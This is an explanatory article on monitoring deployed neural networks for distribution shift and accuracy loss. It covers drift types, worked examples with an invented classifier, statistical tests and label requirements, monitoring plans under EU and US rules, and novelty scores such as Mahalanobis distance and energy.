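# Testing whether a deployed neural network still faces the data it was trained for: monitoring input novelty and output accuracy

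## The stationarity assumption and the ways it fails

Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs agree with known correct answers on many examples. Before deploying the network, developers usually measure how often its outputs are correct on examples held back from training, and they expect roughly the same accuracy in use. This expectation depends on the stationarity assumption, which is that the process that produced the examples will keep producing the same kinds of cases, in the same proportions and with the same correct answers. Customers, sensors and diseases change, so the assumption often fails, and operators need a way to check it as new cases come in. They can monitor how unusual the new inputs are and how often the outputs turn out to be correct.

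In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) described the difficulty of showing that a trained network stays reliable in routine use as one of the key factors limiting industrial applications. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on an application that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

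### The assumption in formal terms

Let X be an input and Y its correct output. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Under the stationarity assumption, all cases in training, testing and deployment are drawn independently from the same P(X,Y), so knowing one case does not help predict the next. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) describes this as the standard assumption of traditional machine learning, and *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) calls it the "stationarity assumption" in the context of neural networks.

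Now write f(x) for the output that the trained network gives for an input x. Its accuracy is

accuracy = Σ P(x) × P(Y = f(x) | x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Each input contributes its frequency times the probability that the network's answer to it is right. The weights stay fixed after training, so accuracy can change only if P(X) or P(Y|X) changes. As long as neither does, the held-out cases and the future cases are two samples from the same population, and the accuracy on one sample is a fair estimate of the accuracy on the other. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, attach exactly this condition to estimates from held-out data.

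If a network is correct on 90% of 5,000 held-out cases, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so its true accuracy very probably lies between 89.2% and 90.8%. This margin accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. Testing on five million cases would shrink it almost to zero, but the estimate could still become wrong if the data changed after the test.

The network's own operation does not reveal such a change. A classifier computes a score for each class from whatever numbers it receives and outputs the class with the highest score, without comparing the input with the training data. Conventional software often rejects an input of the wrong type or raises an exception, but machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues,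 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse. The usual measurements of response time and error codes would not detect this decline.

The operator cannot simply compare outputs with correct answers, because those tend to come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may come to light only through an investigation or a later chargeback, and loan default, which emerges months after the lending decision.

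### What can change, and how fast

The joint distribution P(X,Y) is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how probable each correct output is given that input. An input shift is a change in P(X). Statisticians call it covariate shift if P(Y|X) stays the same; a covariate is an input variable. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different correct answer, or the same answers with different probabilities. "Drift" alone means any change in P(X,Y) over time.

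Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate the differences with a program that picks out relevant property news for someone looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but articles about dwelling houses stay relevant, which is a covariate shift. A crisis might bring more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, so the proportion of relevant articles rises. If the reader buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, the relevant articles are now the ones about holiday homes. This is concept drift, and nobody could detect it by examining the articles, because they have not changed.

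The crisis in this example produces a label shift, in which the class proportions P(Y) change while the inputs typical of each class, P(X|Y), stay the same. This definition uses the other factorization of the joint distribution, P(Y)P(X|Y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) assigns that factorization to problems where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Label shift does not in general leave P(Y|X) unchanged, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly notes. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. When 10% of the population is ill, 17% of people show the symptom, and 47% of those people are ill. When illness rises to 30%, 31% of people show the symptom, and 77% of them are ill. The shift is visible in the inputs, and it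 has also changed the probability that someone with the symptom is ill.

A class that was absent from training is a harsher case, because a classifier with two possible outputs gets every member of a third class wrong. If the new class makes up 5% of the stream, a network that is 90% accurate on everything else is 85.5% accurate overall. An input test can detect members of the new class only if they look different from the familiar cases.

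Real changes may not fit any of these definitions neatly. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that in an epidemic the prevalence of a disease changes, and mutations and partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms, which violates the conditions for both covariate shift and label shift. They argue that the decision to raise an alarm should depend instead on whether a shift is harmful or benign. A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than a tolerance the operator has fixed in advance, and benign otherwise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as an excessive loss of performance relative to normal conditions.

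Drift also varies in speed. In another example from Gama and colleagues, a chemical plant causes sudden drift when it replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, while a sensor that wears out causes slow drift. Specialists call slow drift "incremental" if the process passes through intermediate states, and "gradual" if old and new conditions alternate for a while before only the new ones remain. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the same two categories. With either kind, the operator has only weak evidence at first.

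Recurring drift returns to earlier conditions, as when public transport use changes between the working week and the weekend. It need not cause problems. If the reference data (the held-out, labelled data that represent normal conditions) cover whole weeks, the mix of weekdays and weekends stays stable even though every Sunday differs from it. However, comparing a single Sunday with the whole week would still trigger an alarm.

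The terminology is inconsistent. Gama and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger for "concept drift", so researchers who work on data streams had a name for the problem before Bishop wrote about it. Many of them use the term for any change in P(X,Y), and call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) matches virtual drift with covariate shift. The term "dataset shift" comes from the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009). Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found the same idea under "changing environments", "fracture points" and several other labels. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists prior probability shift, target shift and global drift as other names for label shift. Statisticians tend to say "nonstationarity".

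The term "concept drift detector" can mislead a buyer of monitoring software. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two such detectors, D3 and IBDD, which examine only the inputs. Methods that do this cannot detect a change in P(Y|X), which is what many others mean by concept drift.

### Three changes to one classifier

Suppose a classifier assigns each case to one of two classes and makes 1,000 predictions a day. It was correct on 90% of 5,000 held-out cases. The true outcome of a case arrives 30 days after the prediction, but human auditors also label 50 cases a day without that delay. The cases fall into two groups that can be distinguished by their inputs. Group A makes up 80% of cases, and the classifier is right on 95% of them, while group B makes up 20%, and the classifier is right on 70% of them. Overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%, or 100 errors a day.

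Suppose group B grows to half of all cases. The network is still right on 95% of group A and 70% of group B, but because the hard cases are now more common, overall accuracy falls to 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 82.5%, and daily errors rise from 100 to 175. If the operator waits for true outcomes, the network will make 2,250 additional errors in the 30 days before the first outcome arrives.

If group A instead grows to 95% of the cases, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 93.8%. The network is more accurate than before even though the inputs have changed considerably, with group B down to a quarter of its former share.

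The correct answers can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, both within and between groups, which is called concept drift. If this lowers accuracy on group A to 89%, overall accuracy becomes 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 85.2%, or 148 errors a day. A method that looks only at inputs cannot detect this change, even with more data or a better statistic, because the input distributions before and after it are identical.

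| | Accuracy holds or rises | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unchanged | The stationarity assumption holds, or changes in the correct answers do no net damage. Accuracy stays at 90%. | Accuracy on group A falls to 89%, and overall accuracy to 85.2%. Only correct answers can reveal it. |
| Inputs changed | Group A grows to 95% of cases, and accuracy rises to 93.8%. An input test raises an alarm although nothing needs repair. | Group B grows to 50% of cases, and accuracy falls to 82.5%. An input test can warn within a day, and labels show the damage. |

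If the tolerance is below 4.8 points, both falls in the right-hand column count as harmful. An operator who monitors only the inputs will react to the growth of group A but miss the decline in accuracy on that group. An operator who monitors only accuracy can detect both falls, but may detect them late and will have little idea what caused them.

Even in the top left cell, predictions can get worse for one group. With the inputs unchanged, accuracy could fall to 60% on group B and rise to 97.5% on group A while overall accuracy stayed at exactly 90%. Separate accuracy figures for the two groups would reveal the drop.

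Results from real data suggest that the two signals also disagree in practice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, includes experiments with benign shifts in data on incomes and on the readmission of diabetes patients, and concludes that distributional difference and predictive harm are not equivalent. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues used a classifier for 14 pathologies and 239,235 chest radiographs that a hospital system in Ontario had collected before and after the emergence of COVID-19. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites their work as evidence that drift signals from images and outputs can react differently from aggregate performance. Leest and colleagues write that practitioners rely on measures of input drift even though these correlate weakly with actual performance loss,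 and that faults in the data pipeline can also shift the recorded inputs.

It is much less clear how often each cell of the table occurs in practice. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine of them evaluate it in live production.

### Telling a change from chance

Counts vary from day to day even when nothing has changed. If group B makes up 20% of the population, a day's 1,000 cases will seldom contain exactly 200 of its members, so the operator has to decide how large a departure deserves attention. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that nothing of interest has happened, such as that group B's share is still 20%. Under that hypothesis, the daily count of group B members has a standard deviation of about 12.6.

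Suppose 230 cases from group B arrive in one day. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the expected count if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is about 2%. People often misread it as the probability that nothing has changed, but calculating that would also require knowing how common changes are.

The operator chooses a significance level, often 5%, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is no higher than that. An alarm when the null hypothesis is true is a false alarm, and at the 5% level roughly one unchanged day in twenty produces one. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a particular change has really happened. It depends on the size of the change and on the number of observations, and the invented classifier shows how much it can vary:

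- If group B grows to half of the cases, the daily count jumps to around 500, some 24 standard deviations above expectation. The power of the count test is practically 100% on the first day.
- The auditors' 50 labels are far less sensitive. At 90% accuracy they should contain about 5 errors. Nine errors give a p-value of 5.8% and ten give 2.5%, so the alarm sounds at ten. With accuracy down to 82.5%, ten or more errors turn up on only about 38% of days.
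- If accuracy falls to 85.2% through concept drift, the same 50 labels have a power of about 20%. The count test raises an alarm on about 5% of days, exactly as it would if nothing had happened.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the null hypothesis. When group A grows to 95% of the cases, the count for group B drops to about 50 and the count test raises an alarm. That alarm is statistically correct because the share has changed, even though the operator has no use for it. Rabanser and colleagues test a null hypothesis of this kind, that old and new inputs have the same distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test the hypothesis that the error rate (or another measure of loss) has not risen by more than the tolerance. A benign shift satisfies their hypothesis, so an alarm during one is false. Their test needs the correct answers for at least some cases.

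Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed, because the result depends on which stretches of data the analyst compares and there is usually no way to verify that an alarm marked a real change in the underlying process. In their experiments on 11 data streams, conventional learning methods often did better than methods that adapt when a detector raises an alarm.

The objection seems strong against an alarm that reports only that the distribution has changed. It is weaker against a claim about accuracy, because the operator can use fresh labels to check whether accuracy has fallen from 90% to 82.5%, within a known margin of error. The operator must still decide which days' labels to average, and the older the labels included, the smaller a slow decline will look.

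## Writing the monitoring plan before deployment

Writing down the comparison period, accuracy measure and alarm threshold before launch prevents the operator from choosing them later to get a preferred result. After seeing the first weeks of data, an operator can usually find one combination that raises an alarm and another that does not. Writing the plan early also lets the operator check whether the available labels could reveal the drop in accuracy they are worried about.

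Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as beginning with a choice of expected behaviour, a baseline for comparison and an acceptable range. Many organisations seem to lack these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice.

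### What to log

For every prediction, the operator needs to store the input exactly as the network received it, the score for each class, the time, the network version and a case identifier. The identifier is needed to match an outcome that arrives 30 days later to its prediction. The embedding, the vector of activations that a hidden layer produces for the input, is also worth storing. At 512 numbers per case, the embeddings for the invented classifier's 1,000 daily predictions would take up about two megabytes.

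The log should also cover the data pipeline that prepares the inputs. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how active they are. If users really become less active, more of them will leave. If the software fails to match some users to their activity records and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, although users' behaviour hasn't changed. The monitoring team can't tell these cases apart from the recorded inputs alone, but it can if the log also shows how many users the software matched and how old each source table was.

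Rao and colleagues report a worry that records of use may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. To protect privacy, an operator might delete the raw inputs after a few months and keep only novelty scores and outcomes, but could not then try a better novelty score on the old cases.

### Which reference data

The reference data must not come from the training set. Training has adjusted the weights to fit those cases, so the network is usually more accurate on them than on new ones. If the operator used the invented classifier's 97% accuracy on its training data as the baseline, accuracy would seem to have fallen by seven points on the first day. Comparisons of inputs would also be misleading. A common novelty score is the distance from an input to the nearest training case, which is zero for a training case, so every new case would look unusual by comparison.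 Cases that developers used to choose between versions of the network cause a milder form of the same problem, because the developers kept the version that happened to do well on them.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) show how to reuse the training data when there are no labelled cases to spare. They split it into three parts, train a separate model on each pair of parts, and use the remaining part as that model's reference data. Users still receive predictions from a model trained on all the data. The method requires three additional training runs, which may be prohibitive for a large network, and it tracks the errors of those three models rather than the errors of the deployed one.

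Leest and colleagues allow two kinds of reference batch, held-out test data or data from an earlier period when performance was acceptable. The operator can keep the batch fixed or let it roll forward, for instance by comparing each week with the week before. A rolling reference adapts to harmless long-term change, but it can also miss slow drift. Suppose group B, on which the classifier is right only 70% of the time, grows by a quarter of a percentage point a week. After two years it makes up 46% of cases, and accuracy has dropped from 90% to 83.5%. But each weekly comparison of 7,000 cases with the previous 7,000 has only about a 7% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A comparison with the fixed set of 5,000 held-out cases has about a 90% chance of raising one by the tenth week, when accuracy has fallen by little more than half a percentage point.

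The fixed reference has the opposite fault. If group A grows to 95% of cases and stays there, a monitor with a fixed reference will keep raising alarms about a change that has made the network more accurate. The plan can let a named person replace the reference, but only after checking against recent labels that accuracy is acceptable. The operator should keep the original reference data, because several replacements, each harmless on its own, can add up to a large change that only a comparison with the original will show. A rolling comparison can run alongside the fixed one to detect sudden changes.

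### Weekdays and seasons

The plan also has to specify how the monitor will handle regular cycles. Suppose group B makes up 17% of cases on weekdays and 27.5% at weekends, which averages to 20% over the week. If the test uses a baseline of 200 members of group B every day, a Sunday count of about 275 will be almost six standard deviations too high. The test will also raise an alarm on about two weekdays in three, because the weekday count will be only about 170.

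One remedy is to compare whole weeks with whole weeks, which means waiting up to a week for a result. Another is to compare Sundays with Sundays, which gives a result the same day but uses only a seventh of the reference cases. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new cases within batches before testing them, so that their order inside a batch cannot trigger an alarm. Shuffling within one-week batches removes the weekday pattern.

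Annual seasons are harder to account for because the reference data must span at least a year. If the 5,000 held-out cases are spread evenly over twelve months, each month has only about 420, and a comparison of this December with last December will miss small changes. The comparison also cannot separate the season from other changes during the year. If a network is launched with three months of data, it has no reference for the other nine, so its operator should expect alarms in those months and plan extra audits.

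### The accuracy measure and the tolerance

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose the invented classifier's 100 daily errors are 20 missed frauds and 80 false accusations, and that a false accusation costs one unit and a missed fraud costs ten. The errors then cost 280 units a day. With 50 errors of each kind, accuracy is still 90%, but the cost nearly doubles to 550 units. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the operator choose which loss to monitor, including one that weights errors differently for each class. If an application uses the predicted probabilities themselves, the operator can choose the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The only restriction is that the loss must have an upper limit. If a single case could add an unlimited amount, the operator could not determine how far the measured average might be from the true one,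 however many cases they observed, without further assumptions about the data.

An operator who cares about a particular group needs to measure accuracy separately for that group, which takes longer. About ten of the 50 daily audit labels belong to group B. Detecting a fall in that group's accuracy from 70% to 60% takes roughly 136 labels, or two weeks, by the calculation below.

A cost comparison can help to set the tolerance. Each point of accuracy is worth ten errors a day to the invented classifier. If investigating and retraining costs as much as 1,200 errors, a fall of two points will have done that much damage within 60 days, so two points is a defensible tolerance for a network that will stay in use for years. Podkopaev and Ramdas write the condition for harm as

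R_T > R_S + ε,

where R_S is the expected loss under the original conditions, R_T the expected loss in use, and ε the tolerance. They also allow a relative tolerance (20% more errors than before, say) or a fixed floor, such as an alarm whenever accuracy drops below 80%. A fixed floor is easiest to explain to managers. It also permits a network that started at 95% to lose 15 points unnoticed.

### How many labels the plan needs

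A tolerance is useful only if the operator can collect enough labels to test it. Take a single one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, and treat the old error rate p₀ as known. With n labels, the observed error rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The operator puts the alarm threshold 1.645 standard errors above p₀, which an unchanged network exceeds 5% of the time. For 80% power, the new error rate p₁ must lie 0.842 of its own standard errors above the threshold. Solving for n gives

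n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.15. The numerator is 0.794, dividing by 0.05 gives 15.9, and squaring that gives about 253 labels. At 50 audit labels a day, collecting them takes about 5 days. For a fall to 88%, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator shrinks to 0.02, so the number of labels required rises to about 1,470, or 30 days of auditing.

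These figures are for detecting any fall below 90%. An operator who tolerates a two-point drop wants an alarm only if accuracy is below 88%, so p₀ becomes 0.12 and the same fall to 85% is harder to detect.

| Accuracy after the fall | Labels to show it is below 90% | Approximate days | Labels to show it is below 88% | Approximate days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.5% | 118 | 2 | 242 | 5 |
| 85% | 253 | 5 | 775 | 16 |
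| 88% | 1,471 | 30 | no alarm wanted | – |
| 89% | 5,728 | 115 | no alarm wanted | – |

The audits would detect a two-point fall in accuracy hardly any sooner than the true outcomes. True outcomes start to arrive 30 days after a change, at 1,000 a day, so they supply the required 1,471 labels by about day 32. For a five-point fall, the audits give an answer more than three weeks earlier. To detect a two-point fall within a week, the auditors would have to label 210 cases a day.

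Two simplifications make these numbers optimistic. First, the old accuracy is an estimate from 5,000 cases, and the true figure could easily be 89.2%. In that case, the test with 1,471 labels would raise a false alarm about 27% of the time instead of 5%, and the test with 253 labels about 12% of the time. Second, the calculation covers a single test, so an operator who repeats it every day needs a different method to control false alarms.

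Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the uncertain baseline with an upper confidence bound on the old error rate. In their simulations, using a held-out set of 1,000 cases, this added about 2.5 percentage points to the baseline. For the invented classifier's 5,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, adds 1.9 points at 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of two points, the alarm sounds only when the operator can be confident that the error rate exceeds 13.9%, so a fall in accuracy to 86.5% would almost never trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that take the small variance of the errors into account, because they are tighter.

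### Any shift, or only a harmful one

Researchers disagree about when a monitor should raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues propose retraining a model once the data no longer look independent and identically distributed, while Podkopaev and Ramdas want alarms only for harmful shifts.

The monitor in the first proposal keeps a running measure of the evidence against the i.i.d. assumption. The measure starts at 1, and as long as the assumption holds, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This guarantee applies to any prediction algorithm and any kind of data, and nobody has to define harm first. The method can also detect a change quickly. In one experiment, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. The monitor typically raised the alarm after 29 red wines when it used only the distance from each wine to its nearest neighbour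 in the training data, without any labels, and after 55 when it used the signed prediction errors of a small neural network.

In the same data, the evidence grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy had fallen most. Vovk and colleagues note that a monitor based on prediction errors will not respond to a moderate covariate shift if the model still predicts well, and they consider this correct because no retraining is needed. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. They differ mainly over monitors that use only inputs, and over whether an alarm should depend on the size of the loss.

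Podkopaev and Ramdas support the second point with simulations. In one run, they gradually raised the share of one class from 10% to 45%, which barely affected their classifier. In another, they raised it from 50% to 85%, which harmed the classifier badly. The method of Vovk and colleagues produced similar evidence in both runs, even though Podkopaev and Ramdas had given it a score designed to reflect declining performance. They also found that only sharp changes were detected consistently. The evidence can even shrink after a while, because the method ranks each new case among all the cases seen so far and the shifted data become the "new normal". The rolling reference has the same weakness. Vovk and colleagues had already observed the problem with some of their wine models, where the evidence stopped growing about 900 bottles after the switch.

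These simulations are not an entirely fair test of the original scheme, because Podkopaev and Ramdas used a different rule for accumulating evidence and supplied at most 100 normal cases before the shift, while Vovk and colleagues began with about 1,100 held-out cases. With more normal cases before the shift, the method might have caught more of the sudden shifts, but it still would not have told the operator whether a detected change was harmful. Research on the method continues, for example in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026).

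An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the look of a shift is a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean images, gave it blurred, scrawled-over and displaced ones, and tested whether its error rate had risen by ten percentage points. Only the displaced digits consistently raised it that much, although they look the least damaged to a person.

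Retraining after every detected shift would also take a lot of resources. For the invented classifier it may not be possible at first, because a week after a sudden change the operator has only 350 labelled cases from the new conditions. Vovk and colleagues leave open which data to retrain on, but they suggest working backwards from the most recent cases until a test detects that the older ones no longer match.

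Waiting for proof of harm delays the alarm, because the operator must wait for labels, and the tolerance and confidence bounds add further delay. An overall average can also miss harm to a small group. The operator also gives up the early warning that inputs can provide. If group B jumps to half of all cases, the change is visible in that day's inputs, but the labels take about five days to show that accuracy is below 88%.

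Much of the disagreement disappears if input alarms and accuracy alarms lead to different responses. A change in the inputs is a good reason to check the pipeline and buy more labels, but a poor reason to retrain. With 250 audit labels a day instead of 50, the invented classifier's operator would need about three days instead of 16 to establish that accuracy had fallen to 85%. Where labels never arrive, only input alarms are available, and the operator has to accept that harmless changes will trigger some of them.

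### How many false alarms, and who answers them

At the 5% level, a daily test produces about 18 false alarms a year and a weekly one between two and three. If each takes an analyst two days to investigate, the daily test uses about 36 working days a year and the weekly test about five. Separate tests for each group or input variable multiply the number of false alarms. A team that expects most alarms to be false will soon stop investigating them properly, so it is sensible to start with the number of investigations the team has time for and derive the significance level from that.

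The plan should also state which of two limits on false alarms it uses, both described by Vovk and colleagues. Under their "variable" schedule, the operator chooses a target number of cases, and a false alarm comes after roughly that many on average. In 100,000 simulations with a target of a million cases and no real change, the average was 1.125 million, or just over three years for the invented classifier. But a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000 cases, within the first eleven months. Vovk and colleagues warn that this variability may be a problem where retraining has to be planned in advance. Their "fixed" schedule sets a retraining date and limits the probability of a false alarm before that date to 3%. It suits an organisation that has to book people and computing time, or obtain approval for each new version.

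Someone has to respond to every alarm. Naveed and colleagues found that detecting problems is now largely automated, but people still do much of the investigating and responding. They argue that monitoring works only if responsibilities are clear and the people involved have the information and authority to act. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was "for when an anomaly is detected".

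For the invented classifier, the plan might say that when an input alarm occurs, the analyst on duty checks the pipeline logs that day and may order extra audits without approval. An accuracy alarm goes to the service owner, who has two days to decide whether people should take over some of the cases. The plan should also name a deputy for each of them, since the data can change while they are on holiday.

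### What rules require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 72, providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the paragraph about the plan. Providers must base their monitoring on a plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, whereas the original wording called for a binding template. Article 72 does not set a tolerance, a number of labels or a frequency of testing, so providers decide these themselves.

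The starting date of the monitoring duty is not entirely clear. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus does not postpone. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks legislation, therefore lists the duty for some Annex I products as applicable since 2 August 2026. On that reading, providers would have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply to them, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until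 the later dates.

Systems on the market by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The main American texts are guidance, which the Food and Drug Administration labels as non-binding recommendations. In December 2024 the agency explained how the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes, including retraining, and how the maker will validate them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, but generally needs one for changes that depart from the plan. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency also encouraged makers to describe how they would monitor performance after release.

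The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks on model risk in 2011. It called for ongoing monitoring and for comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers had not used, which is the principle of held-out reference data. A 2021 rule confirmed that such guidance does not have the force of law, although examiners may still refer to it when they review a bank.

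The NIST report records what practitioners find difficult, mainly with generative AI, including missing labels and drift detection, but it imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues also point to memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

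## Scoring the novelty of a single input

A novelty score measures how much one input differs from the reference data. The operator can calculate it as soon as the input arrives, without a label. Much of the research on these scores is called "out-of-distribution detection". Some scores use the input itself, others the embedding, and others the network's output. None of them has a natural cut-off, so the operator also needs the scores of familiar inputs to decide which values are unusual.

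### Density of the inputs

Bishop measured an input's novelty by estimating the probability density of the training inputs, p(x), at that input. The input counts as novel if the estimate falls below a threshold. Where the density is low, the network was trained on few similar examples, so its output is largely extrapolated from distant ones.

A simple estimate centres a bell curve on each of the n training inputs and averages their heights at the new input x:

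p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(x − x_i),

where K_h is a Gaussian density of width h and x_i is the i-th training input. The novelty score is −log p̂(x), so rarer inputs score higher. If h is too small, almost every new input falls between the bell curves and looks novel. If it is too large, the curves fill the gaps where novel inputs might lie.

This works for a handful of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells for three variables but ten billion for ten, which is more than any training set can fill. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables.

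Deep generative models are large networks trained to represent the distribution of their training data. They can estimate densities for images, but they can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier studies that found this, including one by Nalisnick and colleagues from 2019. Li, Lu and colleagues also found that the diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, can fail badly at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They tested another type of generative model, trained on photographs of faces, and found that versions that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting other images.

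An input can have a high density even when almost no data lies near it. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each with a standard normal distribution. The density is highest when every value is zero, which would be a uniform grey image. But a typical image lies about 55 units from that point, and practically none lies close to it.

Even the correct density of familiar inputs, p(x), may not give the best novelty score. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the ideal score is the ratio p_novel(x)/p(x), where p_novel is the density of novel inputs. A threshold on p(x) alone is ideal only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Li and colleagues give an example with one variable, in which familiar and novel values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct density, −2 and +2 get the same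 novelty score, although novel values near −2 are very rare. In random pairs of one familiar and one novel value, this score is higher for the novel value 85.5% of the time. A wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks 92.1% of pairs correctly, which is the most any score can achieve. The operator does not know p_novel before deployment, so every novelty score relies on a guess about it.

### Distances between embeddings

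An embedding has far fewer numbers than an image, and training has shaped it to separate the classes. This makes distances between embeddings more useful than distances between raw inputs.

To calculate the Mahalanobis distance, the operator first averages the training embeddings of each class c to get a mean μ_c. The covariance matrix Σ then describes how far embeddings typically spread around their class means in each direction. For a new input with embedding e(x), the score is

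s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the typical spread. If embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a point five units from the mean scores 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second.

The method needs only about one megabyte to store Σ for embeddings of 512 numbers, and a small matrix calculation for each new input. But the method assumes that every class forms a single ellipsoid of the same shape, and the distance includes all directions, even those irrelevant to the novelty in question. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they kept only the most useful directions for a given set of novel images, detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average. The useful directions differed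 from one set to another, so an operator could not have chosen them in advance.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids the assumption about shape. It is the distance from the new embedding to the k-th closest embedding in a stored set of training cases, where k might be 10 or 50. Storing 50,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about 100 megabytes. A simple search compares each new case with all of them, which is manageable at 1,000 predictions a day but can be a burden for a service that handles thousands of images a second. The stored embeddings may also reveal information about the people in the training data. Distances are also larger in sparse regions. If the training set has few members of group B, on which the invented classifier is right 70% of the time, ordinary members of that group may look novel.

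Both distances fail if the embedding lacks the features that make an input novel. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image in only 53.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

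### Scores from the output layer

The output layer produces a raw number z_c for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

q_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Developers often treat q_c as the probability of class c. The maximum softmax score takes the largest of these values as the network's confidence, and a low value suggests a novel input. The score requires almost no extra computation because the network already calculates the logits.

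Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give the same 88% confidence as logits of 10 and 8. The energy score, which *RankOOD* (2025) defines as −log Σ_j exp(z_j), also depends on the logits' overall size. It is −2.1 for the first pair and −10.1 for the second, and higher energy suggests novelty. The overall size is not always a reliable signal, because the usual training objective stays the same when a constant is added to all the logits and so does not directly give familiar inputs low energy.

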